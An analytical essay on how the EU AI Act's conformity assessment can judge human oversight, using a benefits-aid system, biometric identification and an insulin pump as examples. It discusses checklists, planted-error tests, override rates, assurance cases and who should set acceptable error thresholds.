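Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) map the AI Act's assessment routes in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks whether testing and certification organisations are competent.

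Most systems in Annex III, including those for education, employment and public benefits, go through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own technical documentation and quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products), and no notified body takes part. A company that sells benefits software therefore decides for itself whether its oversight measures are commensurate, at least until an authority asks about them.

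Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by a notified body. Their provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Separate rules apply where police, immigration or asylum authorities use the system. If the oversight standard is late, more biometric systems could therefore need outside assessment, but the aid system's provider would still assess its own system.

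The pump is assessed under the procedure in EU medical device law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14. Jacobs and colleagues criticised the original version of this arrangement because some product laws let an assessor examine a product without examining the organisation behind it. They also warned that the Commission's proposed amendments would allow an assessment of the organisation alone. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) avoids both problems by requiring the notified body to assess both the manufacturer's quality management system and its technical documentation. The notified body must then keep the quality management system under surveillance. It can also run its own tests, which could in principle include tests with overseers.

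| | Aid system | Biometric identification | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses it before sale** | The provider | The provider or a notified body | A notified body |
| **Does an outside body keep checking the provider's procedures?** | No | Only if a notified body did the assessment | Yes |

Makers of some other products, such as certain machinery, can avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, they can do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's design requirements, including human oversight.

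Notified bodies for medical devices can start assessing AI under their existing approval if that approval covered certain AI Act requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for a separate designation within 18 months of the amendments' entry into force. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) gives that date as 27 July 2026, so the deadline falls in late January 2028, about six months before the duties that apply to the pump begin.

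Jacobs and colleagues consider a single inspection inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. An organisation can describe excellent procedures on paper, but whether it follows them becomes clear only over time. They therefore object to internal control, which involves no later surveillance by an outside body. Their argument applies to human oversight even if the software never changes, because caseworkers leave, quotas rise and people fall into habits.

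Outside assessment is no guarantee either. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment under device law, so the Act does not class AI in them as high-risk, even where a mistake could be fatal.

### What a checklist can establish

In their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues describe ways to gather evidence for an assessment, from simple checklists to experiments with overseers. They turn Article 14 into sample checklist items: the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, the overseer has had adequate training on what the system can and cannot do, and there is a stop button.

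An auditor can check such items quickly, but oversight can meet all of them and still fail. The caseworker who approves 400 recommendations a day without opening the files has attended a training course. If her employer also briefly warned her about automation bias and added a stop button to her screen, she would pass the check but probably still approve recommendations without opening the files.

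*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic list, which breaks the Act's requirements down into concrete checks. Each check is either a control, which concerns procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how a system behaves. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. Three of those seven concern users' consent and preferences rather than an overseer's work. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that the list is exhaustive, but an assessor could complete the oversight part without watching anyone look for an error.

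The most detailed checklist is in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). Researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo wrote its 94 items and 488 guiding questions for recruitment software that uses another company's language model. Several questions call for evidence that a safeguard works, not just that it exists.

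| Sample item, paraphrased | From | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can an operator take control at any time? | Buscemi and colleagues | Whether the operator notices when to do so |
| Do tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions? | Buscemi and colleagues | Whether anyone reads them |
| How does the system log overrides? | Punzi and colleagues | Whether the overrides were right |
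| What workload limits does timely intervention require? | Punzi and colleagues | Whether the deployer respects them |
| What tests or drills show that overseers can detect anomalies? | Punzi and colleagues | What result is good enough |

A provider could answer the last question fully by reporting a test in which overseers caught 30% of the errors. One question on the "commensurate" clause is whether the provider has identified measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which only restates the legal requirement.

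A checklist with 488 questions is also no longer quick to use. Langer and colleagues observe that one could keep adding items indefinitely, for instance on the skills an overseer needs or the longest time anyone should spend on the task. They also warn that a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

### What an experiment adds

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice its errors, intervene when necessary and override the outputs that are incorrect. Unlike a checklist, an experiment measures the share of errors that overseers detect. A provider can also use experiments to compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a recommendation.

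Testing oversight takes expertise in studying human behaviour, which a small software company may not have. The Act lets small and medium-sized companies submit simplified technical documentation, but their systems must meet the same design requirements. Test results from one setting may also not apply in another. Langer and colleagues point out that overseeing an autonomous vehicle may take sustained vigilance, while overseeing hiring or credit decisions may take training in ethical reasoning.

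It is unclear how often a provider should repeat the experiment. New staff or a software update can invalidate an old result, and a provider that builds on another company's model may know little about what an update changed. Punzi and colleagues note that the Act entitles such a provider only to fairly general documentation of the model, while the authorities receive a more detailed version. The provider can negotiate for more information in the written agreement that the Act requires with its suppliers. Early notice of model updates would be worth asking for.

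Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. This saves money, but a checklist can give a clear result even when the caseworker catches no errors. It would be better to require an experiment whenever the provider relies on people to notice errors, and to use checklists for things an assessor can verify directly, such as stop buttons, access rights and logs.

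### A test for the aid system

The provider of the benefits software could test its oversight like this:

1. Recruit caseworkers from several benefits offices, including new staff and people who dislike the software. The provider's own trainers would do too well.
2. Give them their usual screen, caseload and interruptions, but use copies of old files so that no family's income depends on the test.
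3. Have someone outside the design team prepare 50 wrong recommendations, based on mistakes that came to light through appeals and audits. Some should be omissions, such as a supplement the software missed, because people find these harder to catch.
4. Mix the planted errors into a stream of correct recommendations.
5. Before the test starts, write down what counts as catching an error, the lowest acceptable detection rate, and the highest acceptable rate of wrong overrides.

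The limit on wrong overrides is necessary because a caseworker who overrode every recommendation would catch every error.

Suppose the pass mark is a detection rate above 80%. Catching 44 of the 50 errors wouldn't demonstrate this, because caseworkers whose true rate was exactly 80% would catch 44 or more about 10% of the time by luck. They would catch 45 or more only 4.8% of the time, so 45 is the lowest score that shows a rate above 80% with 95% confidence.

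The number of planted errors determines how often good overseers fail:

| Planted errors | Catches needed to show a rate above 80% | Chance that overseers with a true rate of 90% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 50 | 45 | 62% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% |

If a test includes fewer than 14 errors, even catching all of them isn't enough, so a provider confident in its oversight has a reason to pay for a larger test.

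These figures treat the planted errors as independent trials. If five caseworkers each get ten errors, the trials aren't quite independent, because one careless person could miss most of their ten. With even a mild correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the 50 errors would give about as much information as 26 independent ones. If 25 caseworkers each got two errors, the 50 would give about as much as 45 independent ones. Testing many people briefly is therefore better than testing a few at length, although a short session may not capture how tired people get by the end of a normal day.

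A provider also shouldn't be able to repeat the test until it passes. Overseers with a true rate of 80% have a 4.8% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten. The Act's documentation rules, which Punzi and colleagues build into their checklist, require test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. An assessor could use these to ask about failed attempts.

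### Why planting more errors changes the result

Planting errors lets the provider test oversight with fewer cases than waiting for real errors. If one recommendation in five is a planted error, 250 cases contain 50 errors. If the provider relies on real errors and 2% of recommendations are wrong, it would need about 2,500 cases to collect 50. At half an hour per case, that is 1,250 hours of work, or about 17 working days for ten caseworkers. Other experts would also have to decide all 2,500 cases independently to find out which recommendations were wrong.

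But a caseworker who finds a mistake in every few files starts to expect one in the next. Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much this could matter. Take the caseworker from the earlier worked example, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct recommendations. Suppose her ability to tell them apart stays the same, she considers an uncaught error ten times as bad as a wrong override, and she adjusts perfectly to how common errors are:

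| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors she catches | Correct recommendations she overturns |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | 4% |
| 10% | 84% | 19% |
| 20% | 92% | 32% |

In a test with errors in one case out of five, she would probably reach the required detection rate. At the office, she would catch little more than half of the software's mistakes. Real people don't adjust this precisely, but experience with rare diseases in medical scans suggests that they do miss more of what they seldom see. The limit on wrong overrides would help expose the problem, since she could reach the required detection rate only by overturning nearly a third of the correct recommendations.

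Planting errors in about 4% of cases would be a reasonable compromise, and a test with 50 errors would then need 1,250 cases. The provider should then compare how often participants override the software in the test and in their ordinary work. If they override 15% of recommendations in the test but only 2% at the office, the planted errors can't explain the whole difference, and the caseworkers were more suspicious during the test than they normally are.

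For the insulin pump, the main question at night is whether an alarm wakes the wearer in time to act. With wearers' consent, the manufacturer could trigger harmless practice alarms on nights they don't know in advance and record how long the wearers take to respond. Several practice alarms a week could teach them to sleep through real ones. Giving 50 wearers one practice alarm each would avoid this and make the results independent of one another.

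### Testing before the provider knows the workload

A provider has to complete its assessment before it knows who will buy the system. The benefits software could go to an agency that gives each caseworker 40 cases a day or to one that gives them 400, and the provider would learn little from a test at 40 about how well oversight works at 400.

The provider could run the test at several caseloads and state in the instructions for use the highest one at which caseworkers passed. If they passed at 40 cases a day and failed at 80, the limit would be 40. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, so an agency that assigned each caseworker 400 cases a day would breach it. Few providers will be eager to publish a limit that makes their product look expensive to run. An assessor could still ask what caseload the provider had tested and treat the oversight as unproven above that.

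Providers can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale, alone or with prospective deployers, if they follow a testing plan and the Act's safeguards. The 2026 amendments extended this option from Annex III systems to products such as the pump, though other laws on such tests still apply. A software company could test its oversight measures in a benefits office, with that office's staff and quotas. The results would be more informative for that office than for the next customer.

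After sale, a system needs a new conformity assessment if it is substantially modified, but not if the agency using it freezes hiring, even though a hiring freeze may weaken oversight more than a software update would.

### What the provider has to monitor after sale

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to monitor a system after it goes on sale, which is called post-market monitoring. The provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and evaluate whether it still meets the design requirements. These include Article 14, so the provider has to keep checking whether people can effectively oversee the system.

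The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can read it before sale. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for detailed rules with a template for this plan. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, the Commission will instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for the aid system begin. The pump's manufacturer may add the required elements to the monitoring it already does under device law, if the protection is equivalent.

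The agency holds much of the useful data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so how much they have to share is open to dispute. The software company would benefit from settling this in the sales contract.

Spain's AESIA (2025) has also published a guide to post-market monitoring, which predates the 2026 amendments. The guide recommends tracking indicators of the system's performance, infrastructure, security and user actions, with an alert when a value leaves its normal range. The user indicators include the number of logins and the number of predictions each user requests, but not an override rate. The guide describes another indicator, "average time between interactions", as the length of user sessions, so it isn't a measure of review time.

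The guide's pump example has the same limitation. An alert goes out when predictions jump from about 45 a minute to 3,640, and supervisors trace the problem to a single device. Such an alert would reveal a faulty pump but not a wearer who sleeps through alarms. To monitor oversight, the manufacturer would also need to know how quickly wearers respond to alarms, how many alarms are false, and how often wearers turn the automation off.

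Another of AESIA's suggestions is more useful for the aid system. For software that recommends staff promotions, the guide proposes that the company assess a control sample of employees by hand, as it did before it had the software. A benefits agency could similarly pick a random 2% of applications and have caseworkers decide them without seeing the software's recommendation. If those caseworkers granted aid noticeably more often than colleagues who saw a recommendation, the agency would have reason to suspect that the software was leading staff to refuse eligible families.

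AESIA also advises providers to keep a history of test results, because a gradual decline is easy to miss when every result is still above the minimum. An agency that ran a drill with 100 planted errors each year might see its staff catch 96, then 92, then 88. All three results are above an 80% minimum, but the decline would be a good reason to look at the caseload.

### What logs and review times reveal

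For each recommendation, a well-designed log records whether the caseworker opened the file, how long she took, what she decided and what reason she gave. The agency can then see how staff use the system.

Review times are better evidence of neglect than of care. If the log shows that a caseworker confirmed a refusal after eight seconds without opening the file, she can't have weighed the evidence in it. But she may have read every page of a file that was open for 20 minutes, or she may have been away from her desk. Setting a minimum review time would probably increase the time that files are open but not being read.

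Patterns in review times across many cases are more informative than the time spent on any one case. If caseworkers spend as long on a simple application as on one with irregular income and three dependants, they are probably not reading either very closely. If review times fall every afternoon, or in the last week of every month, the quota may be too high. A provider could look for the same patterns across all its customers, and might find that staff at one agency take a quarter as long as staff elsewhere.

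Logs are much more useful when the agency can connect them with later outcomes. Punzi and colleagues ask whether a provider's logging system also tracks information from deployers, such as appeals by rejected candidates. If someone successfully appeals a refusal of aid, oversight failed in that case, and the log may show how. But deployers need to keep logs for only six months, and an appeal can easily take longer. An agency that wants to learn from its mistakes should keep the relevant entries until the time for appeals has passed, as far as data protection law allows.

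But appeals give a biased picture, because they leave out families who give up after a refusal, and hardly anyone appeals against being granted too much.

### Why an override rate proves little alone

The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff reject or change. It is easy to calculate from logs and tempting to use as a measure of oversight. A very low rate looks like rubber-stamping, and a higher one looks like independent judgement. But the rate depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on what the staff do. Here are four imaginary agencies, each with 10,000 recommendations:

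| | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Wrong overrides | Override rate | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, attentive staff | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1% | 20 |
| Poor software, inattentive staff | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 1% | 920 |
| Poor software, attentive staff | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 200 |
| Accurate software, distrustful staff | 100 | 90 | 910 | 10% | 920 |

With an override rate of 1%, roughly the rate in Poland's job centres, 20 mistakes could remain, or 920. A rate of 10% is no more reassuring, because distrustful staff who override good software can do as much harm as inattentive staff who accept the output of poor software.

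The agency can tell these situations apart by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of the cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Among 200 accepted recommendations, they would expect to find about 18 mistakes if the software was poor and the staff inattentive, but probably none if both were good. About 90% of overrides would turn out to be right at the agency with poor software and attentive staff, compared with 9% at the one with distrustful staff. At half an hour per case, checking 200 cases takes 100 hours, which is manageable for an agency that handles 10,000.

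Even without a second review, a change in the override rate is worth investigating. If the rate halves in the month that the caseload doubles, reviewers may be checking less carefully, since the software is unlikely to have become twice as accurate in that time. If the rate stays flat after a major update, the agency should check whether the software's errors have also stayed the same, because people can be slow to notice that a system has got worse.

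Comparing caseworkers' override rates can also help if the agency assigns files at random. When one caseworker overrides 0.2% of several thousand recommendations and a colleague overrides 6%, the difference must come mainly from the caseworkers, because their files are alike on average. The comparison doesn't show which of them is right, but the agency can use it to decide whose decisions to sample first.

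The agency shouldn't turn the override rate into a target. Staff who had to override at least 3% of recommendations would find 3% to override, whether or not the software was wrong, and the agency could no longer learn anything from the figure.

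## Can an assessor judge oversight without first fixing the right level?

Suppose the provider of the benefits software runs a careful test in which caseworkers catch 30% of the wrongful refusals. An assessor can check that the test took place and that the figure is correct. But to judge whether this oversight is "commensurate", the assessor seems to need a second figure to compare it with, such as 50% or 80%. Article 14 doesn't provide that figure, and more experiments wouldn't provide it.

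*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with workplace safety and environmental protection. In those fields, researchers can measure how much of a substance people can take in before it harms them, and regulators can base a limit on that amount. Research on AI can show what makes a system discriminate, but not how much discrimination to accept.

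The insulin pump is the easier case because doctors know roughly how far glucose can fall before a person loses consciousness. The manufacturer can use that to work out when an alarm would come too late. Wrongful refusals, however, have no harmless level, since even one can leave a family without income.

### The value judgements inside a verdict

Orwat and colleagues use the term "normative ambiguity" for disagreement about which values apply to a risk, what those values mean or which should come first. An assessor who calls the aid system's oversight commensurate has taken sides in several such disagreements, perhaps without noticing.

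One question is which harms to count. Lost income is the obvious harm. Orwat and colleagues also describe "chilling effects", in which people avoid a service because they don't know how it will judge them. A count of wrongful refusals misses families who are too wary of the software to apply.

People also disagree about what a right requires of the overseer. Orwat and colleagues interpret human dignity to mean that the overseer should not only check that the software works but also consider the applicant's actual circumstances and explain and justify the decision. A caseworker could catch every error without considering those circumstances or explaining and justifying the decision.

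Even taking an average involves a judgement. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of the errors that affect native speakers but only 50% of those that affect recent immigrants. If one error in five affects an immigrant, the overall detection rate is 82%, which would pass a test with a minimum of 80%. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe the same problem with measures of fairness in face recognition. An average can hide a system's failures with one group, while comparing only the best-served and worst-served groups can give a completely different result after a small change in the test.

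The assessor also has to accept some ratio between the harm of an uncaught error and the harm of a wrong override. According to the KIT study, this ratio differs between fields. Doctors usually try hardest not to miss a disease, while criminal courts try hardest not to convict an innocent person. Somebody must also decide how hard to look for problems, for instance how many errors to plant in a test.

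Orwat and colleagues object more fundamentally to tolerable error rates. They argue that a regulator that accepts a certain percentage of people having their rights violated treats those people as having less moral worth than everyone else. This is a serious objection to statements like "40 wrongful refusals are acceptable". But caseworkers without software also refuse people wrongly, so an agency that could tolerate no mistakes could not decide any applications. A target can instead mark the point at which the agency has to change or stop the system, while every family keeps the right to have a wrongful refusal corrected.

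### Thresholds in standards

If a harmonised standard required a detection rate of 80%, the provider with 30% would fail and know why. Such thresholds are common in product safety, where a standard may specify how long a material must resist fire. They make systems easy to compare, and an authority could automate some of the checks.

Gornet and Maxwell think such thresholds are nearly impossible to set for AI at present, because test results depend so much on the situation and the training data. They also think thresholds would be wrong for fundamental rights, because a limit on unfairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination. A company that met the limit could call its system "fair enough" and stop improving it.

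A 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment also finds that precise standards are hard to write for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other non-physical harms. Hennessy and Mügge add in *European standardization in flux* that how much bias may remain in a system is an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies.

These arguments apply much less to the pump. A standard for pumps could set how loud an alarm must be or how soon it must sound after glucose starts to fall dangerously fast, and experts could base both numbers on medical evidence. But the draft European standard on oversight covers high-risk systems in general, so a figure that made sense for pumps would be useless for social aid.

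### Checks of procedure only

The assessor could instead check only whether the provider followed a sound procedure, which seems to be the draft standard's main approach. The software with a 30% detection rate would then pass if the provider had followed every step and written down that 30% was enough.

Gornet and Maxwell see uses for such standards, which can give companies and authorities a common vocabulary, describe how to run a risk assessment and set out the known ways of measuring fairness.

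But Orwat and colleagues expect that if standards cover only procedures, companies will concentrate on complying with them. They also expect a company that assesses itself to reduce risks only to the level it has chosen, and to overlook the option of not using the system. For the aid software, that would mean letting caseworkers decide without any recommendation.

Applicants could also misunderstand the result. A product that meets the relevant EU rules carries the CE mark, which many consumers wrongly take as a guarantee of quality. Gornet and Maxwell recall that some breast implants and glucose monitors with the mark turned out to be seriously defective. A family could similarly take a CE mark on benefits software to mean that someone independent had found its oversight good enough.

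### Minimums set by lawmakers

Parliaments have the democratic authority that standards bodies lack, and lawmakers have already set some minimums. The AI Act requires a two-person check for biometric matches, and Canada requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases. A paper on regulating "humans in the loop" from ECGI, a corporate governance research network, also cites Washington State's facial recognition law. That law requires "meaningful human review", which essentially means the reviewer has the authority to alter the decision.

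Orwat and colleagues prefer legislation to waiting for the courts. A court can rule only after somebody sues, and its ruling may not apply to other situations, so it could take years to establish a clear rule. With legislation, developers know beforehand what they may build. Lawmakers can also set a different minimum for each sector, which is useful because people understand fairness differently in different fields, and sometimes within one field. In medicine, for example, a hospital manager may compare groups of patients, while a doctor has to be fair to the individual patient.

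Existing minimum requirements mostly specify who takes part and what authority they have. The caseworkers who catch 30% of the errors make the final decision and can change any recommendation, so they would satisfy both the Canadian and Washington rules. The ECGI paper makes a related criticism that even when a law puts a human in charge, its detailed requirements tend to concern the algorithm's predictions, as if the algorithm decided alone.

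A parliament could set more demanding minimums for social aid, such as a maximum number of files per caseworker per day or a duty to hear the family before refusing aid. But it would struggle to do this for every use in Annex III and to update the figures as the software changed. The European Commission can partly make up for this by issuing common specifications where harmonised standards do too little to protect fundamental rights.

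### A reasoned case

Alternatively, the assessor could ask the provider for an argument and then look for flaws in it. Engineers call such an argument an assurance case, or a safety case if it is about safety. It consists of a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, evidence for each smaller claim, and the assumptions behind them. The provider also has to explain why the evidence supports the claims, because test results alone don't show this.

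Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator knows its platform better than any inspector does, so it has to show that it has found and controlled the dangers. Since 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended that manufacturers of infusion pumps submit an assurance case when they apply to sell a new model.

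In a case about oversight, the provider would state the risks, the reading of "commensurate" it relies on, the target that follows, and the evidence that people reach that target. It has to name the reading because evidence that is strong on one reading may be irrelevant on another. For example, a high detection rate supports the claim that few wrongful refusals remain, but not that every family had a hearing.

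Here is a short case for the aid system, with invented figures. The software makes 10,000 recommendations, and a caseworker reviews only the refusals.

| | What the provider states | What the assessor can verify | What remains a value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | The software recommends 2,000 refusals, of which about 200 are wrong. Experienced caseworkers decided 400 of them again and found 40 mistakes. | How the provider picked the 400 files, and whether the caseworkers could see the recommendation | Whether to count only lost income, or also distress and families who don't dare to apply |
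| **Reading** | Oversight is commensurate if few enough wrongful refusals remain. | Whether Article 14 allows this reading | Whether families are also entitled to a hearing |
| **Target** | At most 40 wrongful refusals remain, and caseworkers overturn at most 10% of correct refusals. | Whether the provider set the target before the test | Whether 40 is low enough, and whether 10% is too many |
| **Measure** | A caseworker reads the whole file before each refusal and handles at most 40 files a day. | Whether the screen shows the file, and whether the instructions for use state the limit | Whether more staff would be worth the money |
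| **Evidence** | In a test with 500 refusals, caseworkers caught 46 of 50 planted errors and overturned 18 of 450 correct refusals. | Who took part, how realistic the errors were, and whether there were earlier, failed tests | How certain the result has to be |

The assessor then checks whether the parts together meet the target. If the software makes 200 wrongful refusals and caseworkers catch 92% of them, the rate in the test, 16 remain, well below the target. But both figures are estimates from samples. At the pessimistic end of the usual margins of error, the software makes about 255 wrongful refusals and caseworkers catch about 83% of them, which leaves slightly more than 40.

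On those figures the case narrowly fails, and the assessor can ask for larger samples without an opinion on whether 40 is the right target. Insisting on the pessimistic figures is still a value judgement, because it places the burden of uncertainty on the provider rather than the families.

An assessor should also look for ways the conclusion could be false even if all the evidence is true. For example, the provider may have planted only the kinds of errors it already knew about, or caseworkers may do worse with files in a foreign language. The provider would have to answer each doubt with further evidence or narrow its claim.

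### What standards should settle and what providers should disclose

An assessor can't compare cases if every provider measures oversight differently. *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) discusses how standards bodies should deal with "hard normative questions", such as what fairness requires. Standards bodies could answer these questions themselves, but they have no democratic mandate to do so. They could also write down any existing consensus, but companies would then fill the gaps where there is none.

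Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer standards that specify minimum technical testing, documentation and public reporting. Providers would then have less room to answer the hard questions on their own, and local people with the legitimacy to answer them would have the information they need. Gornet and Maxwell support this proposal and would also have regulators and judges decide whether a fairness score is acceptable.

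For the aid system, such a standard could specify how to plant errors, how many to plant, and how to count wrong overrides. It could also require the provider to publish detection rates for different groups of applicants, the caseload used in testing, and the number of wrongful refusals expected to remain, but it would not set whether 40 such refusals are acceptable.

The proposal works only if the people who receive the information have both the power and a reason to act on it. The AI Act already requires providers to tell deployers about residual risks, but according to the KIT study, a deployer may not understand this information, or may ignore it and unwittingly pass the risk on to the people affected. An elected council or an organisation that represents benefit recipients would probably read the same figures more critically than an agency that saves money by refusing people.

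### Could a provider justify any design?

Assurance cases don't rule out the after-the-fact justifications that Langer and colleagues warn about. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

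Setting the target before the test, and disclosing any earlier attempts, makes it much harder for a provider to relax the target after a bad result. An outside body could hold the dated target, so that the provider couldn't later decide that 90 remaining wrongful refusals would be as acceptable as 40.

The provider should also have to compare its design with at least one alternative. If caseworkers catch more errors with the alternative, without making more wrong overrides or taking longer, the provider can no longer call its own design the best possible. The assessor should have a say in choosing the alternative, because the provider could otherwise pick one that nobody would seriously use.

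### Could a provider choose an easy target?

A provider that expects a detection rate of 50% could set its target at 50%, which would leave 100 wrongful refusals. The provider would have made an honest, consistent case and met its target.

The assessor can still ask what the target is based on. If the agency's caseworkers wrongly refused 60 of every 10,000 applicants before they had the software, a target of 100 would leave families worse off, and the provider would have to justify that. The assessor can make this comparison without knowing the ideal number. But it is a poor guide if the agency used to do its job badly, because almost any target would look good if caseworkers had wrongly refused 300 of every 10,000.

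Easy targets are more embarrassing when the figures are published. If an agency can see that one product leaves 40 wrongful refusals and another leaves 100, it has a reason to prefer the first, or at least to ask about the difference. Companies that sell face recognition already compete for good results in tests run by NIST, the US standards agency. But Gornet and Maxwell also expect companies to display whichever fairness measure makes their system look best, so a standard would have to specify which figures everyone publishes.

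### Who gets to decide about rights?

When courts or parliaments restrict a fundamental right, they normally have to show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate to a public interest. Orwat and colleagues object that the AI Act leaves many such decisions to companies, which weigh the right against their own profits. They consider this especially serious in public services, where people can't choose another provider.

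Standards bodies may be poorly placed to correct this. Hennessy and Mügge report that more than 1,000 experts take part in the European committee for AI standards, many of them from large technology companies. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, most experts it consulted thought civil society faced prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time required, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard.

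The European Commission has responded by getting involved in drafting the AI standards "much more than usual", in its own words. Formally, it can't interfere with their content once the standards bodies have accepted its request, but it can refuse to cite the standards in the Official Journal. Hennessy and Mügge warn that more intervention could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation, which depends on the independence of the people who write the standards.

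Independent review would at least take the assessment out of the provider's hands. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) calls for outside audits of all high-risk systems. Under Article 43(6), the Commission could introduce such audits for most Annex III systems, including those for social aid, without a new law. The paper also calls for regular repeat audits, the participation of affected people in audits, and a register of results that they can consult.

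The paper's best example closely resembles the aid system. In Rotterdam, an algorithm that looked for welfare fraud disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. Internal checks neither found nor disclosed this, and outsiders had to reveal it. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that would benefit from compulsory audits, but that doesn't make the example less relevant.

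Outside auditors have no better mandate than the provider to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell point out that accreditation shows that a notified body is impartial and technically competent, but not that it is expert in fundamental rights. An auditor can therefore establish more reliably than the provider that caseworkers caught 46 of 50 errors, but someone else should decide whether 40 wrongful refusals are too many.

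### Green's proposal: justify oversight before adopting the system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives that decision to the public. Green argues that requirements for human oversight let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for harmful algorithms, because there is always a person to blame. He also argues that these policies lack a clear measure of success. He would replace them with a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight.

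First, the agency has to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and show with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. If nobody has tested that form of oversight, the agency has to run experiments before it adopts the system. The burden of proof is on the agency, so a lack of evidence counts against the algorithm. Second, the public can review this justification, and the agency may adopt the system only after democratic approval.

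For the aid system, the provider's assurance case could become part of the agency's justification. The agency would add what the provider can't know, such as its own caseload and how often its staff made mistakes without the software. A city council or parliamentary committee could then accept the target of 40, demand a lower one or reject the software.

The agency could add this to an existing procedure under the AI Act. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems under Annex III could affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must include how they will organise human oversight, and they must report the results to an authority. Article 27 doesn't require experiments or public approval, and Berendt and colleagues criticise it for not requiring the agency to consult the people affected.

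Green's procedure would take time and money, and a small town may be unable to run a proper experiment, though several towns could share one if they use the same software under similar conditions. Democratic approval also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a council that wants to cut spending may accept a high number of wrongful refusals. But people could see the number and hold the council responsible for it at the next election, which they can't do with a software company.

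The proposal is meant for government algorithms and doesn't suit the insulin pump, because deciding when an alarm should sound doesn't require a council vote. Doctors, people with diabetes and a notified body can assess most of the pump's case on medical grounds, and each wearer can decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### How much the assessor still has to assume

With a reasoned case, an assessor can reject much bad oversight without having a target in mind. The provider may have changed its target after the test, left out a foreseeable harm or chosen a design that is worse than an alternative in every respect. None of these findings depends on whether the right target is 40 wrongful refusals or 20.

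But suppose a provider openly aims for a detection rate of 10%, reaches 12% and documents everything. The provider argues that this is enough because the software is so accurate. An assessor could then check how many wrongful refusals remain. If there are still 176 among 10,000 applicants, most people would call the oversight ineffective, and the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) supports that view. But an assessor who rejects the provider's argument on this basis has still applied a threshold, even if it is a rough minimum rather than an exact level.

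The assessor also needs some view of what "commensurate" can mean. Relying entirely on technical limits, with nobody assigned to oversee the aid system, would contradict Article 14(1). The assessor would find it harder to choose between a provider that promises few wrongful refusals and one that promises every family a hearing, since the Act doesn't clearly exclude either reading. If the assessor accepts both, families in two cities could get quite different protection from the same software. Orwat and colleagues criticise this kind of fragmentation because fundamental rights are supposed to be the same for everyone.

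The format itself may favour detection rates, which fit easily into a table of evidence. It is much harder to document that a caseworker took a family seriously. A provider that has to choose a reading will probably choose the one it can prove it meets. For social aid, lawmakers could counter this by requiring a hearing before every refusal and setting a maximum for wrongful refusals. This would also give the assessor a minimum standard for oversight, set by someone with a mandate.
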